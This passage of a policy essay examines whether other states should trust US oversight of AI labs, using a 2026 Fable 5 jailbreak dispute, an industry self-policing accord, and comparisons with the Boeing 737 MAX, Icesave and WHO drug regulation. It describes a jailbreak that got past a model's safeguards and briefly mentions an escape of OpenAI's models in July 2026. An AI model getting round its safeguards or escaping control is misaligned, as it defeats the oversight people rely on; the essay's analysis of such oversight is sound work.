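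On 26 June the government eased the order, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

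So the quarrel left American officials better placed to learn what Anthropic knows, but it may have had the opposite effect with other companies. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make labs less open with the government. A lab that had seen a rival's model taken off the market because of one report from Amazon might well hesitate to share reports of its own.

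### What the allies saw

Allied governments had no part in the decision. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. When the US government relaxed the order on 26 June, every organisation on the approved list was American.

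French politicians took the order as a lesson about dependence. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals and researchers had been using Fable when it went offline. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, concluded that the government had overstated the danger and that doubts about America's reliability as a partner were justified.

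Most of these complaints were about access, and none of the politicians seems to have claimed to know that the jailbreak was harmless. Britain could have had a view on that, because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, as had the US government. Anthropic said that no tester had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of hacking abilities. Yet allies lost the model because of an American decision, whether or not they had relevant evidence of their own or thought the decision was right.

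This is a kind of practical deference, but nobody chose it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. An ally that loses access has not agreed that the United States knows best.

### Repeating a lab or overruling it

The June order exposes a dilemma for anyone who bases a government's claim to deference on its labs' expertise. If the American government repeats what Anthropic says, it adds nothing, since Kenya can hear the same thing from Anthropic. If it overrules Anthropic, it can't cite the superior knowledge of Anthropic's engineers as a reason for Kenya to believe it, since it has just overruled them.

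Both halves of the dilemma are somewhat weaker than they look. A government that tests a model and agrees with the lab does add something, because two independent tests are better than one. The objection applies when a government repeats the lab's conclusions without checking them. This can be a sign of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and observers abroad may find it hard to distinguish from honest agreement.

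A government that overrules a lab may still be relying on part of what the lab told it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argues that this was true of the June order. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to give the public without safeguards. If users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, then by Anthropic's own assessment the public had something dangerous. On this reading, the government accepted Anthropic's opinion of the model and rejected only its opinion of the safeguards.

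Anthropic responded by running the requests from the Amazon report on other models. It found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If this is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but other people can repeat the tests.

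### Evidence of its own

The natural reply to the dilemma is that a government may overrule a lab when it has evidence of its own, but if that evidence is only as accurate as the lab's, their conflicting verdicts cancel out. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the lab judges nine in ten correctly, so it calls 660 models safe, including 30 dangerous ones. If the government runs independent tests that are just as accurate, it will call 90 of those 660 dangerous, and 27 of the 90 will be. When the lab says "safe" and the government says "dangerous", the chance that a model is dangerous is therefore 30 per cent, the same as Kenya would have estimated before any tests.

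Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal.

| What the outside state hears | Chance of danger |
|---|---|
| "Safe" from the lab, which the government repeats without checking | 4.5% |
| "Safe" from the lab, "dangerous" from equally accurate government testers | 30% |
| The same, but the government's testers are right only 80% of the time | 16% |
| The same as the second row, but the government turns 40% of its own "safe" results into "dangerous" | 9% |
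| "Safe" from a lab that hides 40% of its bad results, "dangerous" from honest and equally accurate government testers | 65% |

An honest and competent government is most useful when the lab is hiding something, but a report from a government with a motive to exaggerate is weak evidence. The reply therefore succeeds only if the evidence is the government's own and the government would have reported the opposite result just as readily.

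In June the first condition was only partly met. The finding came from Amazon, and The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. The government was choosing between private experts, some of whom compete with Anthropic. But according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, it also had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

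But the NSA was not a neutral reviewer. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. At least one outsider also disagreed with the result. R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had merely been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

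The government's own AI testing centre may also have disagreed with it. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials had reportedly stopped the centre from publishing such results, so other governments heard its opinion from the company it had examined. This is the reverse of premise 2, which holds that the state speaks for the lab's knowledge.

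The second condition is harder to judge. The usual reason to trust a home state's warnings is that they cost its own companies sales, but that reason is weaker when officials are already feuding with the company, as they were here. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the feud, but the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. An outside state might reasonably place the June order between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, depending on whose motives it trusted less.

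The dispute over access to Mythos is a better example of a government knowing something that its lab did not. In the spring, officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get the model, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off one such company's access, and Anthropic quickly did. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

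The suspicion may have been wrong, but finding out who is behind a company is a job for intelligence agencies, and an AI lab has no special skill at it. If the NSA had intercepted messages between the firm and Chinese spies, the government would have been right to overrule Anthropic, and South Korea would have had good reason to listen. Semafor reported a similar suspicion about Fable itself, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

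A government may use its own evidence to overrule a lab, but the lab's expertise then no longer supports the government's claim. Other states should base their belief on the evidence, and they can reasonably ask to see some of it. This is practical for a jailbreak, because a government can give the technique to a trusted foreign tester without publishing it. Britain's institute already knew Fable's safeguards and could probably have said within days whether Amazon's discovery was serious.

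### The right to decide

Some disputes between a lab and its government would remain even if they agreed on every test result. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. No American company had received that label before, and Anthropic is challenging it in court.

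The break was only partial. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. On 5 June the administration nevertheless told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology.

An engineer might oppose autonomous weapons because she doubts that a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, and the Pentagon would be foolish to ignore her on that point. But she might also think that a machine should never decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is, and her technical skill gives that opinion no extra weight. The government's case was mainly about who decides. In its fact sheet on AI in national security, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House traces the military chain of command back to the voters who elected the president.

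This argument from legitimacy is fairly good against a private company, since nobody elected Amodei. Whether a government should be able to punish a supplier for declining a contract is a separate question, which the courts may address. But the legitimacy argument doesn't extend to other countries, because the chain of command begins with the American people. A president can be entitled to overrule an American company about American weapons without having any standing to settle the same question for Kenya.

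The dispute also makes it awkward for the administration to rely on Anthropic's reputation abroad. Kratsios presented America to the world as the home of the frontier companies in the same year that the Pentagon declared one of them, Anthropic, a security risk.

### When the lab wants stricter limits

In June the government was more cautious than the lab, but by September the positions had reversed. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei called on leading companies to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, and that afternoon he announced an accord with the companies.

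Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company will set up internal controls and bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of its board will then evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

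The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said that about ten people would watch over it and that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amazon had already done some such policing in June. The White House's AI task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

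Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. NPR notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for, or had promised to.

The audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the steps NPR describes sends them to the government or the public. By contrast, accountants who audit a listed company publish an opinion that investors abroad can read. Under the accord, American officials could truthfully tell Kenya that OpenAI has an auditor without knowing what the auditor found. If they also said that OpenAI's models were safe, they would be repeating the company's claim, which is the first half of the dilemma.

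The accord at least makes it fairly clear who does the judging. A foreign government that wants to know whether a company's controls work should ask the company for its auditor's report and treat a refusal as informative.

The disagreement about limits continued after the accord. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI systems should become. Trump's stated position had not changed since September, when he explained why he didn't want to cooperate much with China on AI. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, saying that America was leading.

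Someone who defers to the United States because its labs know the most now gets contradictory advice. The president opposes new limits, while the heads of the two best-known labs want some. If expertise is the reason for deferring, the labs have the stronger claim to deference. Ed Miliband drew that conclusion at the Security Council when he sided with the companies against the White House.

There are two reasons to be careful before following him. First, lab leaders have interests too. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wants rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. The accusation may be unfair, but Anthropic's technical expertise isn't enough for an outside state to rule it out. Second, lab leaders disagree with one another. Zuckerberg and Huang have played down the fear of runaway AI, and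 both run companies full of people who understand the technology. Premise 1 refers to what "the labs" know as if they had reached one conclusion, but they haven't done so on the largest question about their own products.

### Labs that stay quiet

None of the American disputes has a well-documented Chinese equivalent. This may mean that Chinese labs agree with Beijing, disagree in private, or have learned not to disagree. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, citing regulatory reasons. The listing would have been the largest in history. Alibaba is now one of China's frontier labs, and its managers presumably remember the episode, which may discourage them from disagreeing with the government in public.

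Chinese labs seem free to be frank about technical faults. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when Moonshot presented Kimi K3, it warned users that the model might make unexpected decisions on their behalf if instructions were ambiguous. That candour is useful, but it doesn't contradict anything the government has said. A lab that publicly supported the American calls for a slowdown would contradict the foreign ministry, which rejected them in September.

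A lab's silence is evidence that officials haven't changed its verdict only if the lab is free to object. In the earlier example, a government that turned two in five of its lab's bad verdicts into good ones left Kenya with a 17 per cent chance of danger after each reassurance. Suppose the lab is free to object, and does so publicly in half of the cases where officials have changed its verdict. When it stays silent, the chance of danger falls to about 12 per cent. If the lab can't object, the chance stays at 17 per cent.

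By this reasoning, Anthropic's public disputes with Washington make US government statements about its models somewhat more informative, at least where the company has seen a statement and not disputed it. This benefit depends on the company's independence and would shrink if labs became afraid to disagree publicly. Anthropic has reasons to be afraid, since it has federal contracts to protect, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and now knows that the government can switch off its best models in an afternoon.

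## When have states relied on another state's oversight of its own private industry?

Governments routinely rely on regulators in other countries. A Kenyan airline can fly an American jet that no Kenyan engineer has tested, because Kenya's aviation authority accepts most of the testing overseen by American officials. Few countries could afford to test every aircraft or medicine themselves, and the manufacturers usually know more about their products than any regulator does. Aviation, banking and medicines therefore offer some evidence of what happens when a state trusts a foreign government to oversee companies that know more than either government.

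### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX better than anyone. It was a new version of a jet from the 1960s, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild system for tight turns at high speed, then made it much more forceful so that it would also work at low speed. MCAS used one external sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

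The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Authorities elsewhere then validated the certificate by examining a limited number of points themselves and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. The Chicago Convention of 1944 encourages this by obliging states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum.

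The FAA had also earned its reputation, so foreign regulators had reason to trust it in 2017. After the MAX crashes, it invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China and Indonesia, to examine its work on the aircraft alongside its own staff and NASA's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) opens with the safety record up to that point, which was one death among American airline passengers in more than ten years.

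But the FAA had seen much less of MCAS than its reputation suggested. It let Boeing employees grant a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate some work to manufacturers, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA, however, had too few specialists, and some of them had little experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Boeing didn't update all its certification documents as MCAS changed, and those it submitted never described the whole system. A draft of the pilots' manual covered MCAS but the final version didn't, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training never fully understood what the software did. The review team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

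Premise 2 was false for MCAS because the FAA didn't know what Boeing knew. Foreign authorities thought they were relying on the FAA's judgement of the software, but they were mostly relying on Boeing's.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in both accidents. Only eight of the 346 dead were Americans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). Almost all the victims came from countries whose voters had no say over how well Congress funded the FAA or how much work the agency handed to Boeing.

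Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public only a year later. An Ethiopian official might have decided differently about the aircraft after seeing the estimate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the FAA share safety information with other countries after an accident as fully as it can.

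After the second MAX crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Ethiopian Airlines withdrew its MAX aircraft on the day of the accident. China's regulator grounded the MAX on the morning of 11 March, and Indonesia's did the same later that day, while the FAA was telling authorities abroad that the aircraft was still airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union suspended MAX flights. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two crashed aircraft had followed similar paths. The United States grounded the MAX that afternoon.

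The FAA had the best access to Boeing but was nearly the last major regulator to ground the MAX, saying it first wanted to see data linking the two accidents. Other regulators could learn something about the risk from the crash rate alone. According to the letter that introduces the joint review, there is one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX fleet had made roughly 500,000 flights. If it were as safe as the average airliner, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights would be about 1.5 per cent. Airlines have introduced many aircraft over the decades, so one of them might have had two early crashes by chance without being faulty. Still, grounding the MAX for a few weeks would do far less harm than a third crash, and a regulator could see this without knowing anything about Boeing's software.

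Some of the regulators that grounded the MAX early may have had motives other than safety. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival jet. But Singapore and Australia, which had no such rivalry, grounded the MAX a day after China did.

The American investigation was blunter than the international one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it may be partisan, but the multinational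 team had reached a similar view of the FAA's oversight a year earlier.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) insisted on giving its own approval to Boeing's changes rather than relying on the FAA's. It also insisted on reviewing more of the flight controls than MCAS. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. EASA also let pilots silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency, which the FAA had not done. China was the first country to order all its airlines to ground the aircraft, and passenger flights on it did not resume there until January 2023.

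The regulators did some of their work together. Officials and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London in September 2020 to review the new pilot training, as Good Morning America reported. The FAA also appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesigned software, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. EASA has said it will do more to assess American designs itself. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among the world's regulators.

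Foreign regulators still follow the FAA on many matters. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and EASA adopted the order at once. This was an easy decision for EASA, because no European airline was flying that version of the jet. But it is also consistent with the idea that a home state's warnings are easier to believe than its reassurances, since a regulator has little reason to invent a problem that grounds its own country's aircraft.

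### Icesave

In October 2006 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki started offering British savers an internet account called Icesave, which paid more interest than most British banks. It launched the account in the Netherlands in May 2008. By that September, savers had deposited £4.8 billion in Britain and €1.7 billion in the Netherlands.

Landsbanki's managers had the best information about whether it could repay the deposits. British and Dutch officials had less because of the rules of the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. A bank licensed in any EEA country could open branches in all the others, and its home country did most of the supervising. Landsbanki took the deposits through a branch, so Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) was mainly responsible for supervising it. The British regulator could have fully supervised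 a subsidiary, which would have been a separate company with a British licence.

Host countries kept a few powers. The most important here was over liquidity, meaning whether a branch had enough ready money to pay savers who wanted to withdraw. Host countries were supposed to use this power in cooperation with the home regulator.

As part of a rescue agreement with the International Monetary Fund, Iceland's government asked Kaarlo Jännäri, a retired head of Finland's financial regulator, to assess how well Iceland had supervised its banks. In *Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland*, Jännäri (2009) found that Iceland's financial regulator, the FME, had been much too small. It had about 45 employees in 2007, up from fewer than 25 in 1999. More than a quarter of its staff left in 2006, many for better-paid jobs in the private sector. The banks, which funded the FME through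 fees, had also lobbied successfully to limit increases in its budget.

The banks had grown far more quickly than their regulator, the FME. The Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010), written for Iceland's parliament, puts the assets of the three largest at a little over one year's national output at the turn of the century and nine years' output by the end of 2007. If about half the FME's staff worked on banking in 2007, as Jännäri says they did later, each was responsible for bank assets worth about 40 per cent of Iceland's annual output. The commission concluded that the FME could not do its job properly, partly because it hadn't grown with the banks.

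The banks' popularity added to the problem of size. Icelanders treated the bankers as national heroes, and politicians from several parties supported the industry's growth. Jännäri thought the regulators were too timid, but also that they lacked the legal powers to stop the banks and would probably have failed if they had tried. This was quite close to regulatory capture, though nobody needed to bribe or threaten the FME.

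Information was lost at every stage between the banks and foreign regulators. The central bank and the FME tested how the banks would cope if money ran short, and the banks passed. But the authorities had used the banks' own figures without checking them on site. Some banks had counted loans as guaranteed when they weren't, and at least one may have deliberately misreported its position. The authorities had planned their first on-site checks for October 2008, the month the banks collapsed.

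Foreign regulators had trouble getting even this information. Some told Jännäri that the Icelandic authorities answered slowly and played down their concerns to protect the banks. The FME and the central bank considered this criticism unfair. The FME sometimes couldn't say who really owned the banks or how they paid for acquisitions, because it didn't know. Foreign regulators therefore doubted both premise 2 and premise 3, and they couldn't tell from a slow reply which one had failed.

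Investors made a related mistake when they expected Iceland's government to support the country's banks. The Special Investigation Commission explains that the banks owed part of their good credit ratings to this expectation and to the government's low debt. But the government could not have rescued banks nine times the size of the economy. The banks looked safer than they were because they were Icelandic, which was no evidence of the quality of their loans.

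The British regulator did notice the danger. In February 2008 it began questioning Landsbanki about Icesave, and the two sides planned to move the accounts into a British subsidiary. But the transfer would have broken the terms of some of Landsbanki's borrowing, and the two sides ran out of time. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, savers withdrew about £500 million from Icesave in a single week. British officials demanded about £200 million in extra cash reserves. Landsbanki asked the Icelandic authorities to lend it the money, but they refused.

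The FME took control of Landsbanki on 7 October. The next day Britain froze the bank's British assets under its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act. It used a section meant to protect the economy, but the law's name still infuriated Icelanders. Guðmundsson, who led Iceland's central bank at the time, gave its view in *Rebuilding after the financial crisis*. He complained that other countries had responded with hostility and by protecting their own shares of the assets, an approach he said was known to leave everyone worse off overall. That may be true, but each government had good reason to take what it could while it didn't trust the home regulator to be fair.

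Iceland's deposit guarantee fund was supposed to repay each saver up to €20,887, but it held only about 0.5 per cent of the deposits it covered, plus some guarantees from the banks. The British and Dutch governments compensated their own savers and asked Iceland to reimburse them. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in referendums in 2010 and 2011.

The authority that enforces EEA law in Iceland then took the country to the EFTA Court, with support from the European Commission. The court ruled for Iceland in January 2013, holding that European law had required Iceland to set up a guarantee scheme, but had not required the state to pay savers itself when most of the banking system failed and the scheme could not cover the losses. Britain and the Netherlands eventually recovered their payments from what was left of Landsbanki, whose assets turned out to be worth more than many people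 had feared.

So the host countries had left supervision to Iceland without getting a promise that Iceland would pay if that supervision failed. Jännäri traced this to the design of the single market, which had common rules for banks but no common supervisor or deposit guarantee. The EU has since fixed part of that design. It raised the minimum guarantee to €100,000 per saver. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has also directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, so a German saver with money in a large Spanish bank no longer depends mainly on Spanish officials.

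### Regulators that have to pass a test

Medicine regulators have tried to work out how to tell whether a foreign regulator is any good, the problem that caught out Britain and the Netherlands. A drug company runs the trials of its own product, so it normally knows the most about it. But it has to give the trial data to a regulator before it can sell the drug. The government of a country with a large drug industry therefore gets much of the industry's knowledge by law, while the American government has no comparable legal access to what its AI labs know.

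Many smaller regulators use larger regulators' findings. Under the WHO (2020) definition of regulatory reliance, a regulator may give significant weight to another regulator's assessment, but it "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its own decision. If Kenya's regulator approves a drug based on a European assessment and the drug harms people, Kenya's regulator is still accountable, even though the Europeans approved the drug first.

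States rely on foreign regulators to varying degrees. Singapore shortens its review of some changes to a medicine if one of five foreign agencies has approved the identical change. Mexico recognises approvals from certain foreign regulators outright. The countries of the East African Community, including Kenya, assess some medicines together. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists tasks that a country must do itself, such as watching for harm after a medicine goes on sale and inspecting local manufacturers and distributors.

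For years WHO and many aid agencies relied on a category called "stringent regulatory authorities". A regulator qualified mainly by belonging to, or having close ties with, an international council that the drug regulators and industry associations of Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990. Most of the large research-based drug companies were based in those places. In effect, membership or close ties counted as evidence of a regulator's competence, much as being home to frontier labs counts as evidence of a state's competence in the deference argument.

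WHO has now replaced the category with a list of regulators it has examined. Regulators volunteer for assessment under the framework, which WHO launched in 2022. WHO first measures a regulator against more than 250 indicators covering matters such as its legal powers, staff and independence. It then evaluates how well the regulator does the work in practice, and an outside advisory group recommends whether to list it. To qualify, according to WHO (2025), the regulator must meet every requirement for the kind of work the listing would cover.

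In a July 2025 edition of the list, WHO (2025) limits each regulator's listing to specific product types and tasks, such as inspecting factories or authorising new medicines, and includes a column for renewal dates. A country can therefore rely on a foreign regulator for vaccines without having to trust it on everything else.

In December 2025, WHO added Australia and Indonesia to its list of WHO listed authorities, bringing the total to 41 authorities from 39 countries (WHO 2025). The list was still current in August 2026. It includes the regulators of the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland, as well as the European network. The network consists of the European Commission, the EU's medicines agency and 30 national authorities, according to EMA's *European medicines network designated as WHO listed authority*.

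China and India are two of the world's largest producers of medicines, but neither is on the list. Iceland and Malta, which have much smaller drug industries, are on it through the European network. Having an important industry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being listed.

It is too early to say how well the list works, because WHO added the first regulators only in 2023 and no disaster has yet tested whether a listed regulator deserved its place. Indonesia shows why the scope of a listing matters. More than 200 Indonesian children died in 2022 and 2023 after taking contaminated medicinal syrups, many of them made in Indonesia. When WHO announced Indonesia's listing two years later, it singled out the regulator's oversight of vaccines.

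Many countries that import medicines accept a certificate from the exporting country's regulator in place of some or all of their own review, as WHO notes. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the regulator that issued it. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test imported cough syrups, so it depended on checks made elsewhere. In 2022 about 70 children there died of kidney failure, which investigators linked to syrups imported from India. India disputes the link.

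WHO also helps smaller regulators see the reasoning behind an approval. Under one of its procedures, if the manufacturer agrees, WHO gives them the full, unredacted assessment and inspection reports. They are then supposed to decide within 90 days whether to approve the medicine. The reports are much better than a bare statement that a medicine is safe, because a regulator can check whether the trials included patients like those in its country, or whether the drug needs refrigeration that rural clinics don't have.

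APACMed (2026), which represents medical device companies in Asia and the Pacific, reports that governments still fear reliance will weaken their authority to decide for themselves, even though the official frameworks leave the final decision with them. Its members would benefit from faster approvals, so it has an interest in calling these fears mistaken. The fears have some basis, because a regulator with five employees may never have time to challenge a much larger regulator's assessment, even if the rules allow it.

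WHO also still uses the old approach for medical devices. In July 2026, it published a temporary list of 12 authorities (WHO, 2026). It chose authorities that it already recognised or that sat on the management committee of an international regulators' forum, and it plans to evaluate their performance later. The list includes the authorities of China and Russia. WHO warns that anyone who relies on the list is responsible for doing so.

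### What carries over to AI

In each of these industries the companies had the detailed knowledge, and other states relied on a regulator to have examined it.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Icesave | WHO-listed medicine regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew most | Boeing | Landsbanki's managers | Drug companies, which must give regulators their trial data |
| What other states accepted | Most of the FAA's findings | Iceland's supervision of branches abroad | Another regulator's assessment, as an aid to their own decision |
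| How able the home regulator was | Excellent record, but too few specialists and little knowledge of MCAS | About 45 staff for banks worth nine times national output | WHO tests this before listing |
| What happened | Two crashes and 346 deaths; most countries grounded the aircraft before the US did | The bank failed, and a court ruled that Iceland's government did not have to pay savers | 41 authorities listed; no major test yet |
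| What changed | More independent checks by Europe; tighter American rules on delegation | Higher guarantees; a common supervisor for large euro-area banks | Tested performance replaced membership of a club |

The FAA is probably the most favourable comparison for an American government that wants other states to trust it on AI. It had decades of experience, legal power over Boeing and an outstanding safety record, yet it failed to understand a critical flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The American AI testing centre has a few dozen specialists and no power to demand anything from the labs. Even the FAA's delegation to Boeing was stricter than September's AI accord, because the Boeing employees who approved parts of the MAX acted for the FAA, which could take the work back, whereas an AI company's external auditor reports to the company's board.

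Iceland's pride in its banks also has a fairly close parallel in the United States. The White House wants the world to adopt American AI, and one of the testing centre's duties is to resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies. Even an honest official in that position could be slow to tell Kenya about a problem.

The WHO rule that each country still makes its own decision would be easy to apply to AI because the rule doesn't depend on the technology. An international body could also copy part of WHO's method of testing regulators, by checking whether an AI testing centre has enough money, competent staff and protection from political interference. It could do this without first agreeing on how to measure a model's danger.

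The centre's assessments would be much harder to judge than the FAA's, because there are no agreed technical standards for AI. The international team that reviewed the MAX could compare Boeing's documents with numbered regulations and identify the ones the FAA had applied badly. When Anthropic, Amazon and the National Security Agency disagreed in June 2026 about whether one jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious, there was no accepted rule for deciding which of them was right. The American centre's guide to measuring how much a model helps someone make a weapon is still a draft.

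Standards wouldn't be enough by themselves. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe, because complex systems can interact in ways the rule-writers did not foresee. This is likely to be an even bigger problem for AI models, which people use for tasks their developers never tested. But a shared standard at least lets a foreign regulator see what the home regulator checked and what it missed.

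AI regulators also have few past failures to learn from. Aviation became safe partly because investigators spent decades working out why aircraft crashed. More than 100 countries share reports of suspected side effects in a WHO database, so a rare problem that no single country would notice can show up in the combined figures. AI has had some serious incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, but governments have not agreed on what counts as one. Nobody can repeat the MAX calculation for a frontier model, because there is no normal failure rate and no equivalent of a flight to count. A foreign government that doubted an American reassurance would have much less evidence than Singapore had in March 2019.

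Outside states can't judge an AI regulator by its record. Mark Flannery, an economist who advised Iceland's Special Investigation Commission, noted that most countries with large international banks had built them up slowly. Their regulators gained experience supervising big banks, so investors could trust them more. The commission thought Iceland lacked this credibility because its regulator had never supervised the banks through hard times. No AI testing body, including the British one, has that experience. A good record can mislead, as the FAA's did, but foreign regulators were still more justified in trusting the FAA in 2017 than they would have been in trusting a new agency with no record.

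AI oversight also moves faster than aircraft certification. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. Even over almost five years, the paperwork on MCAS fell behind the software. American officials can examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners, and developers may change a model's safeguards after its release, as Anthropic did with Fable. If Kenya spent 90 days studying an assessment, the version it described might no longer be in use.

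Countries can also ground an aircraft once they discover a fault. They can similarly halt the use of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, if the developer cooperates. But if the developer has published the weights, as Moonshot promised to do with Kimi K3, a ban won't remove the copies that people have already downloaded. Relying on a home state's mistaken reassurance is therefore riskier for open models, although foreign governments can test those models themselves.

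The military value of AI would make it especially hard to repeat what happened after the MAX crashes. Although Boeing also makes warplanes, the FAA could let Chinese officials spend two weeks reading the MAX's certification documents because an airliner's flight controls reveal little that would help in a war. A file explaining how Anthropic's Mythos finds flaws in operating systems would help a great deal, so the United States would be very unlikely to show it to China and might hesitate to show it to France. Sharing full reports, as WHO does, would be difficult for the same reason, especially for the models that other countries have most reason to fear.

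Outside states should also expect little compensation if they rely on a home state that turns out to be wrong. Britain and the Netherlands had a European directive on deposit guarantees to cite and a court to hear the dispute, but Iceland's government still didn't have to pay. If Kenya admitted a model because Washington had called it safe, and the model then damaged the country's power grid, Kenya would have no such directive to cite and probably no court to hear its claim.

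## What does being home to the labs give a state, if not better knowledge?

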